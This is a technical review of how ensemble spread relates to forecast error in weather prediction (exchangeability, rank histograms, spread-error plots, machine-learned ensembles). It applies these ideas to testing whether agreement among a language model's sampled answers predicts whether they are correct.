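Dirkson and Buehner show that an unbiased ensemble can pass both standard tests, matching spread to error and producing a flat rank histogram, and still be unreliable. Such an ensemble meets only the first of their three conditions for exchangeability: equal means, equal variances and equal covariances.

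They work out what happens to the comparison of spread and error when these conditions fail. After the correction for ensemble size, the average ensemble variance minus the squared error of the mean has the expected value

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ

Here Δμ is the mean of the members minus the mean of the truth. Δσ² is the variance of a member over the season minus that of the truth. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the sum can be zero even when they are not all zero.

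In one simulation, Dirkson and Buehner gave the truth a variance of 1 over the season and each member a variance of 4. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. Δσ² is then 3 and ΔΣ is 1.5, so the expression equals zero. The average ensemble variance is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, and for a large ensemble the squared error is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8, also 0.7. The rank histogram was flat as well, even though the members varied too much over the season. When they predicted unusual weather, the truth tended to lie among the least extreme of them. In another simulation the histogram was also flat, but the members varied too little over the season, and the truth lay among the most extreme members on unusual days.

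Both faults showed up in reliability diagrams. The exaggerating ensemble, for instance, gave extreme values far too high a probability. A reliability diagram shows this because it groups cases by predicted probability, whereas a rank histogram pools all cases. Drawing separate rank histograms for forecasts of ordinary and unusual weather also works.

Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. In summer, its five-day forecasts of temperature at an altitude of slightly under a kilometre varied too much over the south-eastern United States, but the variance and covariance terms nearly cancelled. After they subtracted the mean bias, the histogram was roughly flat and spread appeared to match error, although the ensemble still predicted extreme warmth too often.

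The usual remedy can even make a forecast worse. In another of their examples, the members have twice the truth's standard deviation over the season, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between each member and the truth. For a large ensemble, the average variance is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0, so the ensemble seems to have too little spread, and its rank histogram is U-shaped. The correct remedy is to reduce the spread by halving every forecast's distance from the seasonal average, which lowers both the ensemble variance and the squared error to 0.1. Adding random noise to the members also flattens the histogram, but it increases their already excessive variation over the season.

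Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose calculating three statistics separately, for each place and each forecast length:

- the difference in mean between the members and the truth
- the difference in variance over the season
- the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the truth

Because the three stay separate, faults cannot cancel each other out. For comparisons with observations, the variance of the measurement errors is subtracted from the variance of the observed values.

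### Ranking numerical answers

Rank histograms can be drawn in the same way for a language model's numerical answers. A tester asks each question nine times, orders the answers and finds where the true value ranks among them. Ranks do not depend on units or scale, so one histogram can combine questions about populations, prices and percentages. In an average of squared errors, the questions with the largest numbers would dominate.

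Ties will be far more common than in weather forecasts, because models produce certain numbers much more often than others. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), 100 requests to GPT-4o-mini for a random number from 1 to 100, at a temperature of 0.8, produced only eight different values, and 1,000 requests added two more. Answers to factual questions may repeat more or less often. If the truth equals one or more of the samples, the tester should choose at random among the ranks the truth could take, which keeps a calibrated model's histogram flat. Heinrich uses random choices of this kind to draw a histogram with any number of bars, and relates the result to the probability integral transform, the probability that a forecast gave to values up to the truth.

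Repetition also makes confident errors easy to see. Suppose a model gives the same number nine times on every question and is right on 70% of them. For the 30% it gets wrong, the truth always falls in one of the end bars. For the rest, the answers tie with the truth, and breaking the ties at random puts a fifth of these questions, or 14% of the total, in the end bars too. The end bars therefore hold 44% of the questions, instead of the 20% they would hold in a flat histogram.

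Published tests mostly measure coverage, the share of true values inside an interval, and often the model states the interval. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), 11 models searched a collection of news articles and then forecast 1,000 quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models had to state ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved 79.1%, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, achieved 61.5%. All 11 gave wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, when their central estimates were further off. However, stated ranges are not ensembles, and a model may describe its uncertainty badly even if its samples have the right spread.

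Coverage also gives only the combined height of the end bars, so it cannot separate a model whose ranges are too narrow from one whose estimates are all too high, as the GRAPES temperatures were. Counting misses above and below the range separately would help distinguish these cases. Qin and Andriushchenko report that coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. This drop may reflect a conditional bias, but sorting by the true value can make such a bias appear, because even a perfect ensemble tends to underestimate the values that turn out largest. Sorting by the model's average answer avoids this problem.

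Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, came closer to testing the distribution that samples come from. They asked models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers in whole powers of ten. For GPT-4o-mini, they also read off the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and collected the most probable answers until their combined probability passed a target.

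| Target | Truth inside the model's stated range | Truth inside the set built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's own probabilities were much better calibrated than its statements about them. The 90% intervals from those probabilities were nearly right, but the truth fell outside the 99% intervals ten times as often as it should have. A rank histogram of many samples from such a distribution would have tall end bars. Some of the extra misses at 99% may come from the company's interface, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens, and some may come from the answer key, whose values are estimates.

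Samples can have too little spread even when the prompt specifies the spread. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked 11 models to draw values from known distributions. When each value came from a separate request, ten of the models failed every statistical test. The prompt for human heights specified a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models' samples had standard deviations between 1 and 6 cm. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, half the specified value, 48% of real heights would fall outside the range of nine normally distributed samples, as in the table of shapes above.

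Other work measures the spread of numerical answers without comparing it with the truth. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to predict how widely a model's answers would vary, using the model's internal state before it had generated any answers. They describe the resulting intervals as well calibrated, but the networks learned to match 100 samples from the same model, and an interval can match those samples perfectly while missing the true value most of the time.

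Dirkson and Buehner's statistics would also apply to numerical answers, preferably after taking logarithms, though this is an extrapolation from the weather literature and not an established test. The mean difference would show whether a model guesses too high overall, and the variance difference would show whether it exaggerates the contrast between large and small quantities. If its samples correlate at 0.98 with one another but only at 0.90 with the truth, they share errors that their spread does not reflect. The questions should cover a fairly narrow range of sizes, because answers running from one to a trillion would bring both correlations close to 1 even if the model's estimates are poor.

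### Answers in words

City names such as Canberra and Sydney have no meaningful order, so the right answer to a question about capitals has no rank among the sampled answers. The closest replacement for a rank histogram is a reliability diagram that shows how often answers are correct at each level of agreement.

The main information the diagram loses is the direction of errors. In a rank histogram, a slope suggests bias and a U shape suggests too little spread, although neither sign is certain. In the diagram, both faults appear as majority answers that are right less often than their agreement implies, so a tester can't tell whether the model's samples are too similar or vary properly around a wrong belief. The diagram also tests only the most common answer, while a rank histogram uses the positions of all the members. The diagram is stricter in one respect, because it groups questions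 by what the model answered and can reveal faults that cancel out in a rank histogram.

A tester can recover part of what the end bars show by counting how often the right answer is missing from the samples. If the right answer behaves like one more sample, it should be missing from nine samples as often as a tenth sample gives an answer that none of the nine gave. In the earlier example, with seven answers of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne, only Melbourne occurs once. One sample in ten therefore differs from all the others, so the expected rate for questions with this pattern is 10%. If a tenth sample is new on 8% of a set of questions but the right answer is missing from the first nine on 25%, the model's answers vary too little or centre on the wrong ones. This check follows from exchangeability, but it too is an extrapolation and not an established diagnostic for language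 models.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A wrong entry in an answer key, or a grader who rejects a correct answer, corresponds to a faulty thermometer. This comparison extends Hamill's warning about observations and is also not a published result.

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions. On half of them, all the samples agree and the model is right 98% of the time. On the other half, agreement is 0.5 and the model is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of the entries in the answer key are wrong, at random, and that none of the model's wrong answers match a wrong entry.

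| Agreement | Really right | Marked right | Real error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 980 of 1,000 | 931 of 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 of 1,000 | 475 of 1,000 | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The faulty key more than triples the apparent number of confident errors but barely changes the result for uncertain answers. The AUROC also falls from 0.81 to 0.77, even though the model's answers are the same. Someone who saw only the measured figures might conclude that the samples were too similar and raise the temperature to make them vary more.

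If a careful check of some entries shows that 5% of the answer key is wrong, the tester can divide the measured accuracy by 0.95, which restores 98% and 50%. Dirkson and Buehner make much the same kind of correction when they subtract measurement error from the observed variance, which requires the errors to be independent of the forecasts. Independence is doubtful when another language model does the grading. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model under test, it will mark a confident error as correct, and the diagram will overstate how reliable agreement is.

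## What has the record of weather ensembles shown about spread and error?

In decades of past forecasts from weather centres, ensemble spread has predicted error, most clearly when the spread was unusually small or unusually large. But it has often predicted error only slightly better than estimates that need much less computation, and how much better depends on which sources of error the ensemble members represent.

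### How weather centres make the members

A forecast can go wrong because its starting state or its model was inaccurate. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, include in model error the coarse grid and the approximate treatment of processes too small for that grid, such as cloud formation.

Weather centres have used different kinds of perturbation to represent errors in the starting state. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) describes ECMWF's 2004 ensemble, which shifted the starting states of 50 members along 25 "singular vectors", the patterns of small error that grow fastest in the first days of a forecast. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) instead "bred" its patterns by running forecasts side by side and repeatedly shrinking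 the differences between them, so that the fastest-growing differences came to dominate. In 1997 it both added these patterns to its best estimate of the atmosphere and subtracted them from it, according to *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts* (Toth, Zhu and Marchok, 2000).

Perturbing the model's physics represents the processes that the grid cannot resolve. A conventional model calculates the average effect of the clouds in a grid box from the conditions in that box, even though different clouds can occur under the same conditions. A stochastic scheme draws the effect at random from a plausible range, separately for each member. Centres can also vary the model itself. Grimit and Mass describe two eight-member ensembles at the University of Washington. Both used starting states from several weather centres, but only one varied the model between members.

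An ensemble that perturbs only the starting state tends to have too little spread because every member uses the same imperfect model. The model's mistakes move all the members in the same direction, which adds to the error but not to the spread. Kühbacher and colleagues note that many forecasting systems are still underdispersive, with spread that grows too slowly compared with the error.

One study compared spread and error in Lorenz '96, a small set of equations that imitates the atmosphere's chaotic behaviour. It has eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. The full equations served as the truth, while the forecast models contained only the slow variables and estimated the effect of the fast ones. The simplest model estimated this effect with a fixed curve, a method that earlier studies had found to give poor spread. Adding random noise that persisted from one time step to the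 next made the spread grow faster early on and brought it closer to the error.

Another version drew the curve's four coefficients at random from the range that the data allowed. With so much data, this range was tiny, and all the members had practically the same curve. Uncertainty about the coefficients could not represent the varying behaviour of the fast variables, which remains however much data the modeller has.

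### What operational ensembles have shown

Toth and colleagues tested NCEP's ensemble with a measure equivalent to agreement among sampled answers. They used 14 members' forecasts from March to May 1997, covering most of the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. At each grid point, they divided the possible heights into ten ranges that were equally likely in the long-run climate, and counted the members in the range that contained the most. The forecast succeeded if the true height fell in that range. They compared the 10–15% of cases with the most agreement to the 10–15% with the least.

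| Days ahead | Success rate, most agreement | Success rate, least agreement | Success rate of a single high-resolution forecast, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 36% | 65% |
| 4 | 71% | 17% | 34% |
| 12 | 35% | 11% | 15% |

The 12-day forecasts with the most agreement and the 1-day forecasts with the least were both about as successful as an average 4-day forecast. However, the table leaves out the 70–80% of cases in the middle, where agreement should be less informative. Toth and colleagues also ranked all places together, so part of the contrast may come from regions that are always easier to forecast. Even at one day ahead, about one in twelve of the high-agreement forecasts was wrong, although nearly all the ensemble members fell in one range.

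They add that small spread is more informative than large spread. When the members stay close together, the error should be small unless the model is wrong. When the members scatter, the forecast may still turn out well, because the starting state may happen to be more accurate than was assumed in building the ensemble. They therefore treat spread as a sign of how large the error could be, not of its expected size.

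Whitaker and Loughe predicted that spread would be more useful where it varied more from day to day. They tested this on NCEP's operational forecasts and found that the link between spread and skill was stronger in regions where spread varied more. According to NOAA, the test covered only two winters, too short a period to explain why the spread varied. In the 21-year simulation that followed, spread varied most where recurring large-scale weather patterns altered the jet streams. Whitaker and Loughe also found that a short record makes it hard to decide what counts as extreme spread at a given place.

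Correlations between spread and accuracy have been modest. Grimit and Mass list more than a dozen studies, on subjects from tropical cyclone tracks to rainfall, and conclude that the correlation generally does not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Hopson and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin, at four forecast lengths between one and ten days.

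### Hopson's alternatives to the plain correlation

Because the ceiling on the correlation differs from one system to another, Hopson and colleagues rescale the measured value:

score = (r − r_ref) / (r_perfect − r_ref)

Here r is the measured correlation, r_perfect is the ceiling for the same system, and r_ref is the correlation from a simpler forecast of the error. With r_ref set to zero, the four rainfall results are between 49% and 74% of their ceilings. The forecasts with the lowest raw correlation, 0.33, also have the highest ceiling, 0.68, so they look worse after rescaling. The scores improved at longer forecast lengths.

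The rescaled score does not show whether the spread varies enough to be worth calculating. For this, Hopson and colleagues use the ratio

g = (average spread)² / average of (spread²)

If the spread is the same every day, g equals 1, and a fixed error estimate works just as well with far less computation. In Houtekamer's model, g equals exp(−β²), so the values of β that Grimit and Mass consider typical, 0.3 to 0.5, correspond to g between 0.91 and 0.78. In the Brahmaputra forecasts, g moved towards 1 at longer forecast lengths, so variations in the spread became less useful even as the spread came closer to its theoretical best.

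Hopson's 2014 paper, *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, separates the question of whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble from the question of whether those variations correspond to variations in the expected error. It examines both questions using temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. An earlier conference abstract by Hopson, Knievel and colleagues (2013), *Verifying and Postprocesing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship*, gives the ensemble sizes as 30 and 51 members. Statistical correction raised the link between spread and error to the level of a perfect ensemble, but it reduced the information that the varying spread could carry, a loss that the rescaled correlation alone would not show.

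### What spread has to beat

The value of r_ref depends on the reference forecast, and a weak reference makes spread look more useful than it is. The easiest reference to beat assumes the error has the same distribution every day. Jewson's *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* summarises 2003 and 2004 tests against this reference, using a year of daily ECMWF temperature forecasts for London Heathrow. All the methods below corrected the ensemble mean in the same way and differed only in how they set the expected size of the error. Jewson scored them by the probability they gave to the temperatures that occurred.

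| Expected size of the error | Result |
|---|---|
| The same every day, from past errors | The reference |
| The ensemble's spread, unchanged | Significantly worse, and at short range worse than using the climate average |
| The spread times a constant | Worse than the reference |
| A constant plus a multiple of the spread | Very slightly better than the reference |

The unchanged spread did badly because it was too small. Multiplying it by a constant failed because it exaggerated the difference between good and bad days. Suppose the spread averages 1 °C and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 °C, while the typical error averages 1.5 °C and ranges only from 1.35 to 1.65 °C. Multiplying the spread by 1.5 gives the right average, but the predicted errors then range from 0.75 to 2.25 °C. Adding a constant as well lets the forecaster set the average and the range separately.

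With that method, the spread was a statistically significant predictor of uncertainty up to ten days ahead, but the improvement from using the spread was too small to detect on data Jewson had not used for fitting. The fitted uncertainty varied by only 5–20% of its average level. If those figures are standard deviations, the formula for a perfect ensemble gives a correlation between spread and error of no more than about 0.07 to 0.25. Jewson could not tell whether the true uncertainty at Heathrow hardly varied or the ensemble failed to track the changes. The ensemble mean was far more useful than the spread, and varying the corrections by season also helped a great deal.

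Roulston used ECMWF forecasts for North America in 2004 to compare spread with two other easily computed predictors of error. These were the average error of the past 30 days at the same place and how steeply the forecast field changed around it. For four-day forecasts of the 500 hPa field, spread accounted for 18% of the variation in the size of the error (a correlation of 0.43), past errors for 7% (0.27) and steepness for 6% (0.25). Spread alone did almost as well as all three together. Spread was also the best predictor for temperature near the ground, but there past errors supplied an appreciable part of the information.

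Spread did better in Roulston's study than in Jewson's, partly because the studies were designed differently. Roulston combined 2,911 grid points, so a predictor could do well just by separating places where forecasts are usually good from places where they are usually poor. Jewson used data from one airport and measured improvement in the final forecast rather than correlation with the error. Both used only about a year of forecasts because centres change their models often.

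Hopson and colleagues use a baseline that is harder to beat, in which the expected error depends on the size of the forecast. Suppose forecasts of 2 mm of rain typically miss by 1 mm and forecasts of 40 mm miss by 15 mm. Ensemble members also tend to differ more when they predict heavy rain. Spread and error will then be correlated even if spread does not show which 40 mm forecasts are more reliable. A table of past errors, sorted by forecast amount, would give the same information without an ensemble.

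In the Brahmaputra forecasts, this reference did better than ECMWF's spread on the rescaled correlation. When Hopson and colleagues grouped the forecasts by spread, the reference was slightly better than the ensemble at short range and slightly worse at long range. They consider comparison with this reference a truer test than comparison with a constant error. By extension, disagreement among a language model's samples should have to predict error better than past error rates for the same subject and type of question, since a user with some marked answers could calculate those rates without repeated sampling.

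### Binned spread-error plots

Dirkson and Buehner point out that forecasting centres often tune and monitor their ensembles only by comparing average spread with average error. In *New metrics for verifying ensemble spread* (2012), Du, at the US weather service, called this comparison and the rank histogram over-simplified and in many cases misleading. Du proposed measuring separately whether an ensemble has the right amount of spread and whether the spread is useful for predicting error.

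A binned spread-error plot tests both. The forecaster sorts the cases by spread, divides them into groups of equal size, and plots the root mean square spread of each group against its root mean square error. The points should lie close to the diagonal. The three ensembles below each have an overall spread and error of 2.2 °C, so all three would pass the usual comparison.

| | Error when spread is 1 °C | Error when spread is 2 °C | Error when spread is 3 °C |
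|---|---|---|---|
| Spread tracks error | 1.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Spread exaggerates the differences | 1.8 °C | 2.1 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Spread carries no information | 2.2 °C | 2.2 °C | 2.2 °C |

The second ensemble resembles Jewson's Heathrow forecasts after a correction to the average spread. Its low-spread forecasts are nearly twice as inaccurate as they appear. This would matter most to someone who acted only on forecasts whose members agreed closely.

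Roulston drew plots of this kind from successive blocks of 1,000 forecasts. Spread gave the straightest line and covered a wider range of errors than the predictors that took less computation, although its correlation with individual errors was only 0.43. Roulston plotted the average absolute error, so a perfect ensemble would have given a slope of about 0.80 instead of 1. Chance variation in the measured spread lowers the slope further, for the reason Kolczynski and colleagues demonstrated.

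Grouping forecasts by spread makes the relationship between spread and error easier to see, but also easy to overstate. Hopson and colleagues correlated spread with average error across groups and found a correlation close to 1 for a perfect ensemble at every forecast length. After they allowed for the limited sample and for errors in the observed rainfall, the range of plausible correlations for ECMWF's ensemble overlapped with the ranges for both a perfect ensemble and forecasts paired with randomly chosen observations. With only a few groups, spread and average error can correlate strongly by chance. They also suggest making a separate rank histogram for each spread group, which would show whether the truth falls outside the members' range too often when the members agree closely.

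### Machine-learned ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Many recent weather models are neural networks trained on past weather, and the early ones were deterministic. A deterministic network, like a language model under greedy decoding, always gives the same output for the same input, so developers have to add randomness to get any spread.

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, fed a new pattern of random noise into their network at each six-hour step. They trained it to minimise the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises both inaccurate members and the wrong amount of spread. In tests on the weather of 2020, their 50-member ensemble had slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours, then too little, and gradually approached a flat rank histogram. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, added random noise to an existing deterministic model, Aurora, which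 increased its parameter count by only 0.64%. They deliberately left out uncertainty about the starting state and used a further correction to balance the spread.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured what each source of randomness contributes. They started from Aardvark, a network that forecasts directly from raw observations. Its encoder turns the observations into an estimate of the current atmosphere, and its processor steps that estimate forward in time. They added learned noise to the encoder to represent uncertainty in the observations. To represent uncertainty in the model, they applied dropout to the processor, switching off randomly chosen parts of it. Pairing each of seven noise draws with each of seven dropout draws gives 49 ensemble members. The table shows spread divided by error, averaged over six weather variables.

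| Source of spread | Starting state | Day 1 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder noise only | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Dropout only | none | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

With the encoder noise alone, the ensemble would have had far too little spread. The combined spread-to-error ratio was 0.95 on day 5, and Almeida and colleagues reached these figures without correcting the spread afterward. In the same comparison, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 1.24 on day 1 and then settled just above 1, so too little spread is no longer its main fault by this measure.

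Although its ratio was near 1, the new ensemble was less accurate than ECMWF's. Its continuous ranked probability score was 71% worse on day 1, but only 9–17% worse by day 10. The faults that Dirkson and Buehner describe can also cancel out in an average ratio.

Almeida and colleagues checked whether the encoder noise represented uncertain observations by withholding data from the most influential instrument, a satellite sounder. The encoder's share of the variance was 13% on day 1. Its contribution rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while dropout's contribution changed by about 10% at most. The total variance changed by no more than 4%, so a user looking only at total spread would hardly have noticed the missing data.

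Calibration was weaker at individual weather stations, where ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and from 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. In *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also report that their ensembles, which generate detail at about 28 km from climate simulations at about 300 km, are not yet well calibrated. Some bias remained even when the coarse input was perfect.

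The same ensemble can also have the right spread for one quantity and the wrong spread for another. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes ensembles made by randomly altering the parameters of existing networks, with ten members for each of 112 starting dates in 2023 and 2024. The spread was about right at individual grid points. But for averages over the whole map at ten days, the spread was 3.2 times the error in the ensemble made from GraphCast, 2.5 times in the one made from AIFS, and 0.66 times in the one made from SFNO.

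The ratios exceed 1 because each member keeps one altered set of parameters throughout the forecast, which shifts its whole map in the same direction. Suppose the members have a spread of 1 °C at each of 100 places, and each member's temperature is averaged over those places. The spread of these averages is 0.1 °C if the members differ independently from place to place, but 1 °C if each member is warmer or colder than the others by the same amount everywhere.

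## Does agreement among a language model's samples predict a correct answer?

Language models are right more often when their samples agree, but the strength of this link depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. Ding found a weak positive link on hard science questions. The link was stronger in tests of general knowledge and open-ended mathematics.

### Ding's audit of the GPT-4.1 family

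Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had collected as an assignment. Some compared the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, nano, with the mid-sized mini. Others compared mini with the full-size GPT-4.1, and the rest compared mini answering directly with mini reasoning in writing first (chain-of-thought prompting). They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people sampled each question under each condition.

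Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The table gives some of the GPQA results.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer wrong | Results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
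| nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| mini, reasoning in writing | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than mini. Withholding every GPT-4.1 answer with agreement below 0.8 would remove nearly a quarter of its answers and lower its error rate only from 52% to 48%. For mini with written reasoning, the same rule would remove 41% of answers and lower the error rate from 42% to 28%.

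Each of these figures is one point on a risk-coverage curve. To draw the curve, Ding ranked the questions from highest to lowest agreement and plotted the error rate among the questions answered so far against the share answered. If agreement is informative, the curve starts low and climbs to the overall error rate. Of the three curves Ding compared on GPQA, GPT-4.1's was the highest and the one for mini with written reasoning was the lowest. Most of GPT-4.1's agreement scores were so close to 1 that they gave little basis for ranking the questions.

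In a perfect ensemble, agreement would match the frequency of right answers. At most 20% of the answers with agreement of 0.8 or more would be wrong, and GPT-4.1's average agreement of 0.89 would mean 89% accuracy instead of 48%. Small samples exaggerate agreement, but with 50 samples per question the effect is much too small to explain the gap.

The rank correlations need a different yardstick. In a calibrated ensemble, the covariance between agreement and correctness equals the variance of agreement, so their ordinary correlation is

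r = s / √(a(1 − a))

where s is the standard deviation of agreement across questions and a is the accuracy. Ding reports only averages, so any value of s is a guess. If a is 0.5 and s is 0.3, a calibrated ensemble would have a correlation of 0.60. The rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 that Ding found for mini on AIME may therefore be close to the best possible, although mini's agreement there was still well above its accuracy. With an average agreement of 0.89 and an s of 0.15, the formula gives 0.48, more than twice GPT-4.1's correlation on GPQA.

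### The rerun, the Claude check and the limits

The course members had not recorded which dated version of each model they used, so Ding reran 48 GPQA questions on known versions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini, 0.89 against 0.82, though both were right on 48% of the questions. The rank correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a difference that could easily be chance. The rerun confirms that GPT-4.1 was overconfident, but it adds little evidence for the main audit's finding that agreement ranks GPT-4.1's answers less well than mini's.

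Ding also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, 36% were wrong for Opus 4.7, the largest model, 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for the small Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's rate is consistent with calibration, under which at most 20% of these answers would be wrong. The rank correlations were 0.44 for Opus, 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.29 for Haiku. As with GPT-4.1, the largest model was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 0.94, but not the most accurate. However, Sonnet's accuracy was 63% and Opus's was 58%, a difference of only two or three questions. Ding could not set the temperature or stop these models from reasoning internally, and calls the check exploratory.

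The main audit also has limitations. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and Ding chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier results. Some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which inflates the count of confident errors. The rerun used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and the audit included no models trained to reason at length before answering.

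### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind agreement more directly. They stated it in three ways:

- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers to the same question than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.
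- A correct answer is more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Only the last of the three statements can be used in practice, because it does not require knowing which answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues drew 30 samples per question and measured similarity mainly by the share of words two answers had in common. Their eight datasets covered question answering, summarization and translating requests into database queries. All three statements held on average in every dataset. They held less reliably for individual questions, partly because one question supplies little data. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the researchers had to pool about five questions per group before the third statement passed a significance test in 60% of the groups.

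They then used each answer's average similarity to the other samples as its confidence score. The table shows results for their best averaging method. "Selective accuracy" is the accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over every possible cut-off from keeping almost none to keeping all. The last column gives the selective accuracy of a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, which is a − a ln a when overall accuracy is a.

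| Dataset | AUROC, similarity | AUROC, average token probability | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 62% | 83% | 92% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 35% | 57% | 72% |
| Spider (database queries) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 21% | 35% | 54% |

On TriviaQA, similarity therefore achieved about 60% of the possible gain. These results are much better than GPT-4.1's on GPQA, but the test was easier in two ways. First, for the question-answering sets, Xiao and colleagues also judged correctness by word overlap, so a right answer in unusual words could count as both dissimilar and wrong. On Spider, where they ran the queries to check them, the AUROC was the lowest of the three. Second, they mixed samples from six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. Samples drawn at 1.5 are likely to be both unusual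 and wrong, which makes errors easier to predict from similarity. The models, such as Granite 13B and Code Llama 34B, are also old.

### Newer models and the guessing ceiling

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, which has open-ended mathematics problems, agreement among samples predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the Qwen3 models. Across all eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on GPQA.

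Part of GPQA's difficulty comes from lucky guesses. Althoubi supposes that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If c is the chance of guessing correctly and a is the accuracy, then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The right answers that come from knowledge can all rank above the wrong answers. Lucky guesses look just like unlucky ones, so they rank above them only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

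K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions. By this reckoning, it could answer 18% without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were luck. Its AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it looks, because its ceiling was 0.735. The last row of the earlier table of ceilings for calibrated models follows from the same formula, with a = 0.75 and c = 0.5. The formula is generous, because a calibrated model with intermediate confidence in many answers would have a lower ceiling. All eight models scored below their ceilings on both multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing rarely succeeds, the ceilings were 0.98 or higher, so luck can't explain why agreement reached an AUROC of only 0.72 for one of the Qwen3 models.

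Althoubi also tested the effect of reasoning, which Ding's main audit had left out. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Switching reasoning off made the models less accurate, but agreement then predicted correctness slightly better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on MATH-500 and from 0.81 to 0.87 on the other four benchmarks. The larger model showed the same pattern. The effect was inconsistent across individual benchmarks, and it disappeared when Althoubi compared different model families.

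Agreement was the worst predictor of correctness on questions that many people get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, computed from five samples per question, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but both figures are close to zero because the samples nearly always agreed.

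### What a single answer already reveals

Forecasters ask whether spread predicts error better than a measure that takes less computation. For a language model, one such measure is the confidence it states when asked. Ding compared agreement with this stated confidence and with P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, the rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with wide margins of error.

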